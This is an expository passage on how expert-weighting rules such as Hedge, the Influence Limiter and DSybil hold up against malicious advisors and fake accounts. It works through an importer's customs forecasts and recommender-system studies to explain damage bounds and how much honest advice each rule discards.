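The extra loss per round doesn't shrink as the run gets longer, which is why Bayraktar and colleagues conclude that fixed multiplicative weights cannot resist a malicious advisor. They also prove that no strategy can push the long-run loss above $1-\mu^2$ per round, or 0.36 here. That ceiling holds for every fixed factor, however harsh, but at ordinary learning rates Hedge's regret bound gives a much lower limit of $1-\mu+\eta/8$, which is 0.287 when errors halve the weight and 0.209 at $\eta = 0.074$. At that slower rate, the hand-operated strategy adds only 0.003 per round. So a fixed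 rate cannot resist a malicious advisor in an endless run, but an importer with a properly tuned rate and a known horizon has much less to fear from this kind of attack.

The adaptive version lowers the learning rate to $\sqrt{8 \ln 2 / t}$ in round $t$. Each rise and fall in the weights gets smaller, so the attacker gains less each time it alternates, and the long-run loss returns to $1-\mu$ per round. The guarantee is looser over short runs. Over 1,000 rounds, it limits the attacker to adding at most 38 points to the honest advisor's 200, compared with 88 under fixed halving. *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (Ito, 2021) gives another reason to prefer a declining rate. When losses follow fixed probabilities except where an adversary tampers with them, Hedge with such a rate is optimal up to a constant factor, and the tampering adds regret that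 grows only with the square root of the amount of corruption.

How much an attacker gains by holding back also depends on the scoring rule. Under logarithmic loss, a forecaster's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so a confident mistake produces a very large loss. Truong and Kiyavash (2013), in *Optimal adversarial strategies in learning with expert advice*, introduced this model of a malicious advisor and proved that, under logarithmic loss, even an adaptive attacker should lie at every step, because the damage from each lie outweighs the lost credibility. In their experiments, constant lying was also best under squared loss. Under absolute loss, the results pointed to a threshold policy, in which the attacker tells the truth until it has enough weight and then lies.

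### Groups that split their answers

These results concern an attacker that gives one answer per round. Bayraktar, Ekren and Zhang (2020), in *Prediction against a limited adversary*, also let the adversary corrupt at most one advisor and find that its long-run effect depends heavily on how one defines regret. Identical copies fit this kind of model because they act as one heavy advisor. The model doesn't cover the case where the haulage company has some of its accounts lie while the others build up their track records.

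In *Beating the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm*, Aggarwal, Castellanos Joo and Gupta (2017) simulated a group that does this. An adversary controls a tenth of the advisors and secretly decides which answer will count as right in each round. The other advisors answer by coin toss, and a weighted vote decides the group's answer. After each round, advisors who were right gain weight and those who were wrong lose it. The adversary sees the coin tosses before its own advisors answer, then has as many of them answer correctly as it can while still making the vote come out wrong. For example, if the pool has 1,000 advisors and the 900 coin tosses split evenly in the first round, the adversary needs only 51 of its 100 advisors to answer wrongly, and the other 49 can answer correctly.

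Without corrupted advisors, the first correct vote came within two rounds on average. With them, it took longer, roughly in proportion to the size of the pool. In a pool of 1,000, the corrupted advisors' total weight rose for about 11 rounds before declining, whereas a group of identical liars would have lost weight from the first round.

The experiment doesn't measure total harm, though. Its honest advisors have no skill, each run ends at the first right vote, and the growth with pool size is a line fitted to averages of 20 runs. Aggarwal and colleagues also tried a stronger adversary that chooses its victims as it goes, but the computation grows so fast that they could simulate it only in very small pools. The work shows that an attacker can preserve a group's weight by dividing the lies among accounts, but not how long this would work against competent advisors.

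The two-advisor papers also have gaps. Etesami and colleagues simulated four honest advisors against one attacker that started with a fifth of the weight. When the four were equally accurate, the loss was close to that of the two-advisor model with the same starting share, but the match was less close when their accuracies ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. In both cases their average accuracy was 0.5, no better than a coin flip, so the simulation provides little evidence about a pool with real expertise.

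The attacker in these models also knows every outcome, which a haulage company doesn't. Etesami and colleagues also consider the opposite extreme, and show that an attacker with no information about the outcomes can do no better than toss a coin. A real company would fall somewhere in between, and it would have a different aim. It profits from each truck the importer books, so it has no reason to give wrong advice on days when the trucks are needed.

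### Waiting for the shipment that matters

All of these models count every round equally, so the timing of a lie affects the total harm only through the advisors' weights. If the honest advisors never err, a given number of lies does the same total harm in the first month as in the fourth year, because relative weights change only when advisors disagree. The company can therefore save its lies for the mornings when they cost the importer most.

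To agree with the honest advisors, the company needs to know what they will say, which it might learn by subscribing to one of them. In the published version of their paper, Etesami and colleagues (2021) mention a "conservative" attacker that copies the honest advisor whenever it doesn't know the outcome, to keep its credibility for rounds when it does.

A well-informed attacker can increase its share of the weight without copies. Suppose it starts with 1 per cent and the rest belongs to a single honest advisor who is wrong one morning in five. If the attacker is always right and each error halves an advisor's weight, the attacker reaches 99 per cent after the honest advisor has made 14 errors, which takes about 70 mornings. At the slower rate of 0.074 it takes about 620. Pool stuffing gives the haulage company the same share on the first day, even if it knows nothing about customs.

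Suppose the last of the importer's 1,000 mornings brings a vaccine cargo, and an error on it causes 1,000 times the loss of an error on an ordinary shipment. The pool has ten honest advisors that are always right and 990 copies, and a loss of 1 halves an advisor's weight. As before, the importer can ignore the stakes and score every round from 0 to 1, or divide all losses by the largest stake, so that the maximum loss on an ordinary shipment is 0.001. The table shows the importer's real loss out of a possible 1,999, where 1 is the loss from an error on an ordinary shipment.

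| How the importer scores advice | Copies lie every morning | Copies agree until the last morning |
|---|---|---|
| Every round from 0 to 1 | 7 | 990 |
| All losses divided by 1,000 | 1,965 | 990 |

If the importer ignores the stakes, copies that lie from the start have lost practically all their weight by the time the vaccines arrive. Copies that wait until then to lie still have 99 per cent of theirs, and their single lie does about 140 times as much harm as lying every morning would have done.

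If the importer scales the losses, the copies don't have to wait before they lie, because a complete error on an ordinary shipment now leaves an advisor with 99.93 per cent of its weight. After a year of lies, about 250 mornings, the copies' share has fallen only from 99 per cent to 98.8, and on the last morning of the whole period it is still 98. Bringing the copies down to half the total weight would take more than 6,600 ordinary errors, about 26 years' worth. At the rate of 0.074 it would take nearly 62,000. With scaling, the importer therefore learns almost nothing from ordinary mornings.

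Raising the learning rate a thousandfold would make ordinary errors count again. But an honest advisor that misjudged the vaccine cargo by just 0.01 would then lose as much weight as from ten complete errors on ordinary days, leaving it with about a thousandth of its previous weight. No learning rate helps against the patient copies, because their record is identical to the honest advisors' up to the last morning.

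More sophisticated rules, which adapt to the scale of the losses as they go, also have trouble with rare large losses. Their regret bounds usually include an extra term about the size of the largest loss, which theorists tend to dismiss as "lower-order". Moulin, Esposito and van der Hoeven (2025), in *When Lower-Order Terms Dominate*, show that this term can dominate the bound. In their example, a loss is $\sqrt{n}$ with probability $1/n$ and otherwise zero. The average squared loss is only 1, but the largest of $n$ such losses is on average at least $\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{n}$. With 1,000 advisors and 10,000 rounds there are ten million losses, so the "lower-order" term is at least 1,581, while the main term, leaving out constants, is about 263.

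Moulin and colleagues offer algorithms that avoid the extra term and need only a limit on the average square of each loss, but that limit must hold in every round, given everything that has happened before it. This works for a shipment that turns ruinous through rare bad luck, but not for a vaccine cargo scheduled for a known date. On that date, the square of a bad advisor's loss is a million, and a bound that allows for a million in every round is far larger than the total at stake.

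If stakes grow fast enough, no rule for weighting advisors can guarantee losses close to the better advisor's. V'yugin (2010), in *Online Learning in Case of Unbounded Losses Using the Follow Perturbed Leader*, considers a learner that picks one of two advisors at random, with any probabilities it likes. In each round an adversary sets a stake eight times the sum of all earlier stakes and makes whichever advisor the learner favors lose it. The learner's expected loss in that round is at least half the stake, or four times the sum of the earlier stakes, while the better advisor's total loss is at most that sum. The learner's regret, meaning its loss beyond the better advisor's, therefore stays at a third or more of the total at stake, however long the game lasts. V'yugin also gives an algorithm whose regret becomes negligible relative to that total, provided that each new stake is a vanishing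 fraction of the accumulated total. The importer is far from meeting that condition, because the vaccine cargo is half of everything at stake in the four years.

If the importer instead kept a separate set of weights for vaccine cargoes, all losses within the set would be on the same scale, but the importer would still lose 990. The set contains only one round, in which every advisor has its entry weight, so the copies get 99 per cent of the total weight.

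## How does the Influence Limiter cap that harm?

Hedge gives a new advisor a say in the forecast before the advisor has been of any use to the importer. The Influence Limiter makes advisors earn that say. Each one starts with almost no influence and gets more only by improving the forecast. Resnick and Sami (2007), in *The influence limiter*, proposed the rule for recommender systems, the software that suggests films, books and news stories to users. (Resnick also co-wrote the paper on cheap pseudonyms.)

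### Fake raters

A recommender system uses other people's ratings to predict how much a user will like an item. One common method, called nearest neighbor, finds users whose past ratings resemble this user's and averages their ratings of the item. A publisher with a bad book can open accounts that copy the ratings of ordinary customers, so that the accounts count as neighbors of many real users. It then has each account rate the book highly. If the publisher doesn't know anyone's ratings, it can open many accounts that rate other items at random, because a few of them will resemble any given user by chance.

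In *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, Lam and Riedl (2004) designed random attacks and tested them on film ratings, using 25 to 100 fake users at a time. Each fake user rated the target film very high or very low, and rated every other film in the system at random around a typical average. Lam and Riedl suspected that site operators would miss such attacks, because a campaign against a few films barely changes the overall accuracy figures that operators watch. By 2007, people were selling this kind of manipulation. Resnick and Sami's 2008 letter, *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, mentions a side market where people could pay to have their articles rated highly on Digg, a site that ranked news stories by votes.

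Nearest-neighbor systems handle fake data badly because their mistakes don't reliably lead them to discard it. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Yan and Van Roy, 2009) shows that as a user rates more items, the method may drop honest neighbors and keep misleading ones. For another class of recommenders, which do learn from their mistakes, the paper proves that fake data distort predictions by at most $\frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{1}{1-r}$ on average, where $r$ is the fake share of the data and $k$ is the number of items the user has already rated. The logarithm is much the same as in Hedge, and stuffing the pool raises the bound in the same way. In the paper's example, a tenth of the data is fake, and a system that would otherwise be right 80 per cent of the time needs about 21 ratings from a new user to stay at 75 per cent. If 99 per cent of the data were fake, the same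 formula would give about 920 ratings.

Resnick and Sami's guarantee depends only on the number of fakes, not on the honest share. A regret bound combines the harm from bad advice with the benefit missed by ignoring good advice, whereas Resnick and Sami separate the two and limit the harm first. They reason that nobody will bother to attack if an attack can do little damage.

### The algorithm

Each morning, the importer first makes a prediction $p_0$ without any advice, then hears the advisors one after another.

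1. A new advisor receives a starting reputation of $R = e^{-\lambda}$, a small positive number that the importer sets by choosing $\lambda$.
2. When advisor $j$'s turn comes, its influence is $\beta_j = \min(1, R_j)$. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the one in Freund and Schapire's version of Hedge.)
3. The advisor states a probability $q_j$, and the importer moves its prediction a fraction $\beta_j$ of the way there:
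$$p_j = (1-\beta_j)\,p_{j-1} + \beta_j\,q_j.$$
4. In the evening, once the importer knows the outcome, it updates the advisor's reputation:
$$R_j \leftarrow R_j + \beta_j\bigl(\ell(p_{j-1}) - \ell(q_j)\bigr),$$
where $\ell$ is the loss of a prediction against that day's outcome.

Raters in a recommender give ratings rather than probabilities. The site's usual algorithm calculates how a new rating would change its prediction, and the Influence Limiter applies only part of that change.

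The last step compares the advisor's prediction with the importer's prediction just before the advisor's turn, so an advisor earns nothing by repeating it. Resnick and Sami took this comparison from prediction markets, where traders take turns changing a shared forecast and each gains or loses according to how much the change improved or worsened it.

The rule measures loss with a proper scoring rule, under which an advisor expects the best score by stating the probability it believes. The absolute gap that the importer has used so far is not proper, because an advisor that believes the probability is 0.7 expects the smallest loss by saying 1. The squared gap is proper, so the rest of this account uses it. A prediction of 0.9 then loses 0.01 if the shipment clears and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a prediction of 0.5 loses 0.25 either way.

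### Why the damage stays bounded

The improvement that advisor $j$ causes is the drop in the importer's loss when $p_{j-1}$ is replaced by $p_j$. If the loss rises, the improvement is negative and counts as damage. By the central lemma, an advisor's reputation never rises by more than the improvement it causes, and it falls by at least the amount of any damage.

The proof needs only that the loss is convex. Since $p_j$ is a weighted average of $p_{j-1}$ and $q_j$,

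$$\ell(p_j) \le (1-\beta_j)\,\ell(p_{j-1}) + \beta_j\,\ell(q_j).$$

Subtracting both sides from $\ell(p_{j-1})$ gives

$$\ell(p_{j-1}) - \ell(p_j) \ge \beta_j\bigl(\ell(p_{j-1}) - \ell(q_j)\bigr).$$

The left side is the improvement, and the right side is the change in reputation.

Reputation also never drops below zero. Losses lie between 0 and 1, so an advisor can lose at most $\beta_j$ in a round, and $\beta_j$ is never more than the advisor's current reputation.

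Now add up all the rounds. An advisor starts with $e^{-\lambda}$ and ends with at least zero, so its reputation falls by at most $e^{-\lambda}$ in total. By the lemma, its damage can exceed its improvements by no more than that. If one party controls $n$ advisors, their total net damage is at most

$$n\,e^{-\lambda},$$

however long the run and however closely they coordinate. To keep the damage below some total $c$, the importer gives each newcomer a reputation of $c/n$, which means setting $\lambda = \ln(n/c)$. Resnick and Sami call a system with this guarantee $(n,c)$-robust, and add that it holds under mild technical assumptions about the attack.

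Under such a rule, an attacker can lose reputation overall by having one account worsen the forecast so that another can gain reputation by correcting it. Suppose two accounts start with a reputation of 0.1 each, and the shipment clears. The first reports 0, which moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.45 and cuts its reputation to 0.025. The second reports 1, which raises the forecast to 0.505 and its reputation to 0.130. The importer is slightly better off than with the original forecast of 0.5, and the pair's combined reputation has dropped from 0.2 to about 0.155.

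### How fast influence grows

Suppose the importer starts from 0.5 every morning, and an advisor says 0.9 and is right. The starting prediction has a loss of 0.25 and the advisor's has a loss of 0.01, a difference of 0.24. While the advisor's reputation is below 1, its influence equals its reputation, so each correct report multiplies its reputation by 1.24. An advisor that starts with a reputation of 1/10 needs 11 such reports to reach full influence, and one that starts at one in a million needs 65.

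Real advisors are sometimes wrong. If an advisor reports 0.9 and the shipment doesn't clear, its reputation falls to 44 per cent of what it was, which cancels the gain from nearly four correct reports. The table gives typical times for advisors whose stated confidence matches their accuracy, and for one that is never wrong.

| Starting reputation | Says 0.9, always right | Says 0.9, right 90% of the time | Says 0.7, right 70% of the time |
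|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 11 mornings | about 21 | about 107 |
| 1/1,000 | 33 mornings | about 62 | about 320 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 65 mornings | about 124 | about 641 |

Suppose the importer has planned for 1,000 fake accounts and one point of damage, so every advisor starts with a reputation of a thousandth. The haulage company's 990 copies report 0 every morning, and every shipment clears. Each copy moves the forecast by only a thousandth of the remaining distance, but together they bring the first forecast to 0.19 if no other advisor intervenes. The copies then lose reputation quickly, and the next three forecasts are 0.31, 0.42 and 0.48. Over the whole run they add about 0.75 points of squared loss, within the bound of 0.99. Under Hedge, with a learning rate of 0.074, the same accounts kept their majority for 62 mornings.

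### Clones and lucky guessers

If a fully trusted advisor reports 0.9, the forecast becomes 0.9. A clone that reports 0.9 next doesn't change the forecast, and the two losses in the update are equal, so the clone's reputation stays at its starting value even if it is right every day for years.

A clone does gain reputation when it follows an advisor that isn't yet trusted. If both start with a reputation of 0.1, the original moves the forecast only from 0.5 to 0.54, so the clone's forecast of 0.9 can move it further, to 0.576. If the shipment then clears, the clone's reputation rises to 0.120, slightly less than the original's 0.124. The damage bound still holds because the clone's advice cut the importer's loss by 0.032, which is more than the 0.020 it gained in reputation.

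Cloning therefore benefits a party that has good information. With a starting reputation of 0.001 each, 990 clones that forecast 0.9 move the combined forecast from 0.5 to 0.75 on the first morning, while a vendor with one account and the same knowledge needs 33 mornings to reach full influence. The company's accounts can later do at most as much harm as their combined starting reputation plus the improvements they made. But honest vendors have the same incentive to open spare accounts, which increases the number of accounts the importer has to plan for.

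Random guessers gain little influence. If outcomes are coin tosses and the forecast before an account's turn is one half, the account loses reputation on average whenever it forecasts anything else. Its chance of ever reaching full influence is no greater than its starting reputation, so a million guessers that each start with a reputation of one millionth will produce at most one fully trusted account on average. Under Hedge, nearly a million guessers kept most of the weight for about 220 mornings.

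### What honest newcomers lose

The Influence Limiter can't distinguish an honest newcomer from a fake, so it limits the honest one's influence too. Information loss is the useful advice that a defense discards this way, measured by the extra error that results. The always-correct advisor who starts at 1/10 would have saved the importer 2.64 points over its first 11 mornings if the importer had trusted it fully from the start. With the limit, it saves only 1.27, so the information loss is 1.37. If the advisor starts at one in a million, the loss is 14.0.

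Resnick and Sami prove that an $(n,c)$-robust Influence Limiter discards at most $O(\log(n/c))$ from each honest rater, summed over every item that rater rates. They also prove a lower bound of the same order for any robust rule. A lemma in the appendix to their 2007 paper shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose the true chance that the shipment clears is $q$, the advisor reports $q$, and the forecast before the advisor's turn is $p$. With squared loss, switching from $p$ to $q$ would reduce the importer's expected loss by $(p-q)^2$, so the limit can discard at most that much that morning. They prove that, as long as the advisor's reputation is below 1, the logarithm of that reputation grows by at least $(p-q)^2/2$ on average.

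The logarithm starts at $-\ln(n/c)$ and reaches zero at full influence. The last step can overshoot, but by less than $\ln 2$, since no report can do more than double a reputation. So the expected waste before the advisor first reaches full influence is at most

$$2\ln\frac{n}{c} + 2\ln 2,$$

or about 29 points when $n/c$ is a million. A complete proof also has to count mornings after an unlucky run has pushed a trusted advisor back below 1.

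This explains why the bound is the same for strong and weak advisors, although weak ones wait much longer. An advisor that is right 70 per cent of the time needs about 641 mornings to climb from a millionth to full influence, but each morning of its advice is worth only 0.04 points to the importer. An advisor that is right 90 per cent of the time needs 124 mornings, each worth 0.16 points. The total value over each wait is similar, at about 26 and 20 points. But the weaker advisor lacks full influence for most of a 1,000-morning run, and if all the honest advisors are like it, the importer gets little from them for two years.

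### Getting the number of accounts wrong

The importer must choose $n$ in advance, and $n$ must cover every account the attacker will ever open, including replacements. If the haulage company replaces its 990 accounts every night, it uses 990,000 in 1,000 mornings. An Influence Limiter set for a million accounts and one point of damage keeps the total harm below one point, whereas Hedge lost nearly a point a day. However, every honest vendor then has to start at a millionth.

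If the importer underestimates the number of accounts, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the actual number. Suppose it plans for 1,000 and the company opens 999,990, each with a reputation of a thousandth. The bound on damage is then about 1,000 points, which is no protection over 1,000 rounds. The actual damage can also be large. Suppose ten honest advisors speak first and always say 1, the copies speak afterwards and always say 0, and every shipment clears. The first few thousand copies drag the forecast down to zero and lose their reputation when the shipment clears, but the copies after them only repeat that forecast, so they keep their reputation for another day. By this arithmetic, the company controls the forecast for roughly 670 mornings. Under Hedge at a learning rate of 0.074, the same accounts had a majority for 155.

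The order in which advisors speak makes a large difference. The importer could hear them in order of reputation, with the most reputable last. An honest advisor that reports 1 after thousands of copies have pushed the forecast to zero doubles its reputation that evening. The next morning it speaks after all the copies and doubles its reputation again, so the honest advisors regain control after about ten mornings. The damage theorem holds for any order, so this choice doesn't weaken the guarantee. But speaking order won't help if the pool has no honest advisor or if the copies have already earned high reputations.

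For a pool of AI advisors, a trustworthy limit on the number of accounts is the hardest condition to meet. An importer that buys advice from a dozen vendors under contract can set $n$ with some confidence, but it would have no basis for choosing $n$ if anyone could sign up as an advisor.

### Missing outcomes and easy credit

In *DSybil*, a later defense for recommenders, Yu, Shi and colleagues criticize some earlier schemes with proofs for assuming that all users vote in every round and in a fixed order. The damage proof above needs neither assumption. An advisor that stays silent leaves the forecast and its own reputation unchanged, and the order can differ every day. This is even easier with software that answers on request, because the importer can collect all the answers and then process them one at a time.

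The proof does require the system to learn the outcome. A recommender learns whether a film was good only if the user watches it. A fake rater that gives a good film a low rating may put the user off, in which case the system never learns the outcome and the fake loses no reputation. Resnick and Sami list adjusting for this selection bias as an open problem. It doesn't affect the importer's customs forecasts, because the importer learns each evening whether the shipment cleared, whatever it did about the trucks. If it asked its advisors which of three ports to use, it would see what happened only at the port it chose.

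A poorly chosen starting prediction $p_0$ lets an account gain influence without knowing anything the importer doesn't. Suppose nine shipments in ten clear, but the importer starts from 0.5 every morning. An account that knows only this rate can predict 0.9 every day. Starting from a millionth, it typically reaches full influence in about 124 mornings, and after 500 mornings it has about 60 points of reputation, enough for about 80 mornings of complete lies. The theorem still holds, because the account did improve on 0.5, but the importer could have made the same improvement from its own records. If the importer starts from 0.9 instead, the account gains no reputation.

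Oostendorp and Sami, in *The Copied Item Injection Attack*, found people earning credit in this way with little effort on Slashdot, a technology news forum where the ratings of a person's comments affect how prominently their later comments appear. Among 20.8 million comments posted up to January 2009, they identified 735 that were probably plagiarized from older comments rated 4 or 5 on a scale from −1 to 5. The copies had an average rating of 2.15, compared with 1.16 for all comments. On average, a copy scored 0.73 more than the copier's other comments. The search rules were strict, so there may have been many more copies.

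Oostendorp and Sami warn that the Influence Limiter might have the same weakness. An attacker who posts a copy of a popular item knows roughly how people will rate it, so the attacker's fake raters can praise it first and collect the credit. They suggest starting from the average rating of similar earlier items, which would leave the fake raters little to add. For AI advisors, the equivalent of a copied item is any question whose answer the importer could have looked up or guessed from past cases.

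### Misleading the advisors who speak later

The theorem measures an advisor's harm only by the immediate effect of its advice on the forecast. Resnick and Sami call this measure myopic. A non-myopic attack does its harm through later raters. A recommender calculates each new prediction from all the ratings so far, so an early fake rating can distort the prediction derived from the next honest rating, and the honest rater then loses reputation for the error. Resnick and Sami consider this threat more serious in recommenders than in markets, because recommender algorithms are well known and an attacker can easily work out the effect in advance.

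Prediction markets have the same weakness. *Designing Informative Securities* (2012) explains that a strictly proper scoring rule makes honest reporting the best strategy for a trader who thinks only about the current trade. But a trader with several turns may do better by misleading the others and profiting from their errors. *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets* (2012) adds conditions to rule this out, including that traders take part in an order fixed in advance.

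*Informational Substitutes* (2017) proves that, in any equilibrium, every trader reports honestly at the first opportunity if the traders' pieces of information are strict, strong substitutes. Roughly, this means that each piece is worth less when the market already has more of the others. AI advisors trained on similar data may come close to meeting this condition. But the theorem assumes that traders want only to profit in the market, so it doesn't cover the haulage company, which makes its money from trucks.

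The importer can block part of the attack by asking its advisors separately, so that none sees the others' answers or the running forecast. It is harder to stop an attacker from taking the credit that honest advisors would otherwise have earned. Suppose the haulage company has one account, which speaks before one honest advisor. Both start with a reputation of 0.1, and both correctly say 0.9 every morning. After 11 mornings, the company's account has full influence and sets the forecast to 0.9 by itself. The honest advisor then has nothing left to add, and its reputation stays at 0.36.

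On a later morning, the shipment will not clear. The company says 1 and the honest advisor says 0.1. The forecast ends up at 0.68, for a loss of 0.46. If the company had never joined, the honest advisor would have had full influence by then and the loss would have been 0.01. The theorem doesn't count this difference as damage, because it compares each forecast only with the one just before the company spoke, not with the forecast there would have been without the company. The honest advisor's reputation nearly doubles with each lie it corrects, and it has full influence after two lies. This limits the harm if the company lies often, but comes too late if the company was waiting to lie on one important morning.

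### Unequal stakes

The vaccine cargo, which costs 1,000 times as much as an ordinary shipment, is also a problem here. If the importer scores every morning from 0 to 1, an account can start with a reputation of one millionth, give 65 correct reports, and then forecast 0 for the vaccine cargo when it clears. Unless a trusted advisor reports after it, the importer's real loss is 1,000 rather than the 250 from a forecast of one half, yet the account's reputation falls by only 0.75. The bound of one point still holds in units of the score, but in money it could be off by a factor of 1,000.

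The proof suggests a repair if the importer knows the stake before it asks for advice. The importer can measure reputation in real losses, set each advisor's influence to the advisor's reputation divided by the stake, up to a maximum of 1, and multiply each evening's change in reputation by the stake. No advisor can then lose more reputation than it has, and by the same sum as before, total net damage in real losses is at most $c$. With 999 ordinary mornings before the cargo and a starting forecast of one half, no group of accounts could normally have built up more than about 250 points of reputation to use on it.

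Honest advisors have to build up their reputation in the same way. Suppose one started at a millionth, said 0.9 on each of the 999 ordinary mornings, and was right every time. When the vaccines arrive, it has a reputation of about 225, which gives it an influence of 0.225. Its forecast of 0.9 moves the importer's from 0.5 to 0.59. The cargo clears, and the importer loses 168 points, when it would have lost 10 had it fully trusted the advisor.

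## Can any rule withstand an unlimited number of fake advisors?

The Influence Limiter works only if the importer can put a ceiling on the number of accounts an attacker will ever open, and a high ceiling keeps honest newcomers waiting. Resnick and Sami (2008), in *The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems*, ruled out any rule that needs no ceiling and still keeps the damage within a fixed limit. According to their letter of the same year, a rule that holds the damage from $n$ fake accounts to $c$ must, in the worst case, discard on the order of $\log(n/c)$ information from each honest rater. That amount grows without limit as $n$ does, so a rule that had to withstand any number of fakes would have to ignore honest raters altogether.

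### Telling an expert from a lucky guesser

The proof relies on an attack that takes no skill, in which fake accounts rate at random. Until many ratings are in, no rule can reliably tell an informed rater from a fake account. To withstand this attack, a rule has to limit the fake accounts' influence, so it must often limit the informed rater's too.

Suppose shipments clear or fail to clear like fair coin tosses, the importer starts from a forecast of one half, and one honest advisor always knows the answer. Over a very long run, the haulage company brings in its accounts one after another, and each guesses yes or no with full confidence. After $k$ mornings, an average of one account in $2^k$ has a perfect record, which looks exactly like the honest advisor's. If the importer follows such an account the next morning, its squared loss is 0 or 1 with equal probability, compared with a certain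 0.25 if it ignores the account. Each lucky account therefore does 0.25 points of harm on average, and $n$ accounts do $n/(4 \cdot 2^k)$. To keep the average total harm from a million accounts below one point, the importer must wait 18 mornings before it follows anyone. Moving only halfway toward an account's answer shortens the wait to just 16 mornings.

Less accurate advisors are harder to tell from guessers. The table shows roughly how long an advisor's record must be before fewer than one guesser in a million would be expected to match it.

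| Honest advisor's accuracy | Mornings needed | Value of its advice per morning | Value lost while waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 0.25 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 33 | 0.16 | 5.3 |
| 70% | about 140 | 0.04 | about 5.6 |

The Influence Limiter makes the 90 per cent and 70 per cent advisors wait about 124 and 641 mornings, roughly four times as long, so there may be room for improvement. Resnick and Sami note that their upper and lower bounds differ by a constant factor, and suggest looking for better algorithms or a tighter lower bound. But even with a better algorithm, the wait would still grow with the logarithm of the number of guessers. With a billion guessers the perfect advisor has to wait 30 mornings instead of 20, and with an unlimited number, no wait is long enough.

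### How DSybil hands out trust

Yu and colleagues nevertheless claim that DSybil can defend against an unlimited number of fake identities over time. They designed it for sites like Digg, where a given reader finds each story either good or bad and other users vote for the stories they like. In each round the reader picks one story from a set, and the system gets feedback only on whether that story was good. The loss is the number of bad stories read.

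DSybil keeps a trust score for each voter from one reader's point of view. With the settings Yu and colleagues recommend and a threshold of 1, it works as follows.

1. Every new identity starts with zero trust.
2. DSybil adds up the trust of the voters for each story. If any story's total reaches the threshold, DSybil recommends one of those stories, and it doesn't matter which. Otherwise it picks a story at random.
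3. If the reader finds the story bad, everyone who voted for it loses half of their trust.
4. If the story was a random pick and the reader likes it, DSybil divides half a unit of trust equally among its voters who had none. It then doubles the trust of everyone who voted for the story.
5. If the reader likes a story that had already reached the threshold, nobody's trust changes.

The last rule is the unusual one. Yu and colleagues reason that a reader whose trusted voters already point to a good story is getting "enough help", so further votes for the story deserve no reward. Without this rule, fakes could gain trust by voting for stories that everyone likes. After only about twenty doublings, each of a million fakes could have a trust of 1 and be able to push a bad story over the threshold by itself.

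The importer can use DSybil by treating "clears" and "doesn't clear" as the two stories on offer each morning. Suppose ten honest advisors are always right, and the haulage company closes its 990 accounts every evening and opens 990 new ones, all of which give the wrong answer. At first no advisor has any trust, so the importer picks an answer at random. The first time it picks correctly, the ten honest advisors divide half a unit of trust, and the doubling brings each to 0.1. Together they reach the threshold, and the importer follows them from then on, because the company's new accounts never have any trust. On average the importer is wrong on only one morning. Under Hedge the importer lost nearly a point a day to the same tactic, and the Influence Limiter could cope with it only by starting every advisor at a millionth.

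The company does better if it keeps the same fake accounts and has them tell the truth at first. Suppose all 990 copies give the right answer on the morning when the importer first picks that answer. They share the half unit with the honest advisors, and every advisor ends up with a trust of 0.001. As long as all 1,000 advisors agree, their combined trust reaches the threshold and nobody's trust changes, even after a year. When the copies switch to the wrong answer, they have a combined trust of 0.99 and the honest advisors have 0.01, so neither side reaches the threshold and the importer goes back to picking at random. The honest advisors have to double their trust seven times to take over, and the importer will be wrong on about seven mornings before they do. With 999,990 copies, it would be wrong on about 17.

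Yu and colleagues call this a choking attack, because the fakes cut off honest voters' chances to gain trust. They accept it as a drawback of the last rule. The user gets good recommendations while the attack lasts, but that does not protect an importer whose vaccine cargo arrives on the day the copies switch to bad advice.

### A bound that depends on the honest voters

The seven and 17 mornings are instances of a general bound. It depends on both the fake voters and the honest ones, whose effect is measured by a number that Yu and colleagues call the dimension, $D$. They define a guide as an honest voter with the same or similar taste as the reader. In the simplest case, a guide never votes for a story that the reader would find bad. The dimension is the smallest number of guides who have together voted for a chosen fraction $f$ of the good stories, such as 60 per cent. If a single guide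 has voted for that many, $D$ is 1. DSybil doesn't require $D$ or the guides' identities as inputs.

Let $M$ be the largest number of fake identities that vote for any one story, $W$ the largest number of honest ones, and $p$ the minimum share of good stories in each round. The expected number of bad stories the reader ever picks is then at most

$$\frac{1+2p}{pf}\; D \,\bigl\lceil \log_2\bigl(4(W+M)\bigr)\bigr\rceil,$$

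which Yu and colleagues shorten to $O(D \log M)$.

The logarithm comes from the number of times a guide's trust can double. A guide's first share of trust is at least $1/(2(W+M))$, and its trust cannot exceed 2, because a voter with a trust of 1 brings any story to the threshold alone and so stops gaining. Each of the $D$ guides can therefore double its trust at most about $\log_2(4(W+M))$ times. Each random pick by DSybil has at least a $pf$ chance of hitting a good story that one of these guides voted for, which doubles that guide's trust. This limits the number of random picks. The fakes can also push bad stories over the threshold, but they lose at least half a unit of trust each time the reader picks one. They can regain trust only when a random pick turns out well, and they together gain at most one and a half units from each such pick.

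In the importer's case, one advisor always answers and is always right, $D$ and $f$ are both 1, and $p$ is one half. The bound is then 48 wrong mornings with 990 copies and 88 with a million copies, however long the run lasts.

Yu and colleagues prove that no rule can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Their construction resembles the 1,024 guessers who covered every possible record. Each round offers one good story and one bad one, and half of the identities vote for each. Identities that voted for the bad story never vote again, and the rest split evenly in the next round. One guide can hide this way among $M$ fakes for about $\log_2 M$ rounds, and any rule picks the bad story half the time. Repeating this with $D$ different guides gives an expected loss of $\frac{1}{2} D \log_2 M$.

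Small changes to DSybil can ruin its guarantee. One such change is to choose the story whose voters have the most trust, instead of picking at random, when no story has reached the threshold. Suppose 999,990 copies and ten honest advisors split the first half unit of trust equally. The company can then send in its copies eleven at a time to outvote the honest ten. Each group loses half of its trust when its answer proves wrong, and the next eleven take its place. The honest advisors gain no trust, because the importer never picks their answer. This can go on for about 90,000 rounds.

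### Ten billion fake votes on Digg

To find out whether $D$ is small in practice, Yu and colleagues collected a year of votes from Digg, from August 2007 to July 2008. The data covered 496,622 users, 36,103 stories and almost 45 million votes. They imagined a reader with unusual taste and picked a random 1 per cent of users as guides. Fewer than five guides were enough to cover 60 per cent of the stories, whereas at least 240 would have been needed if every user had voted equally often.

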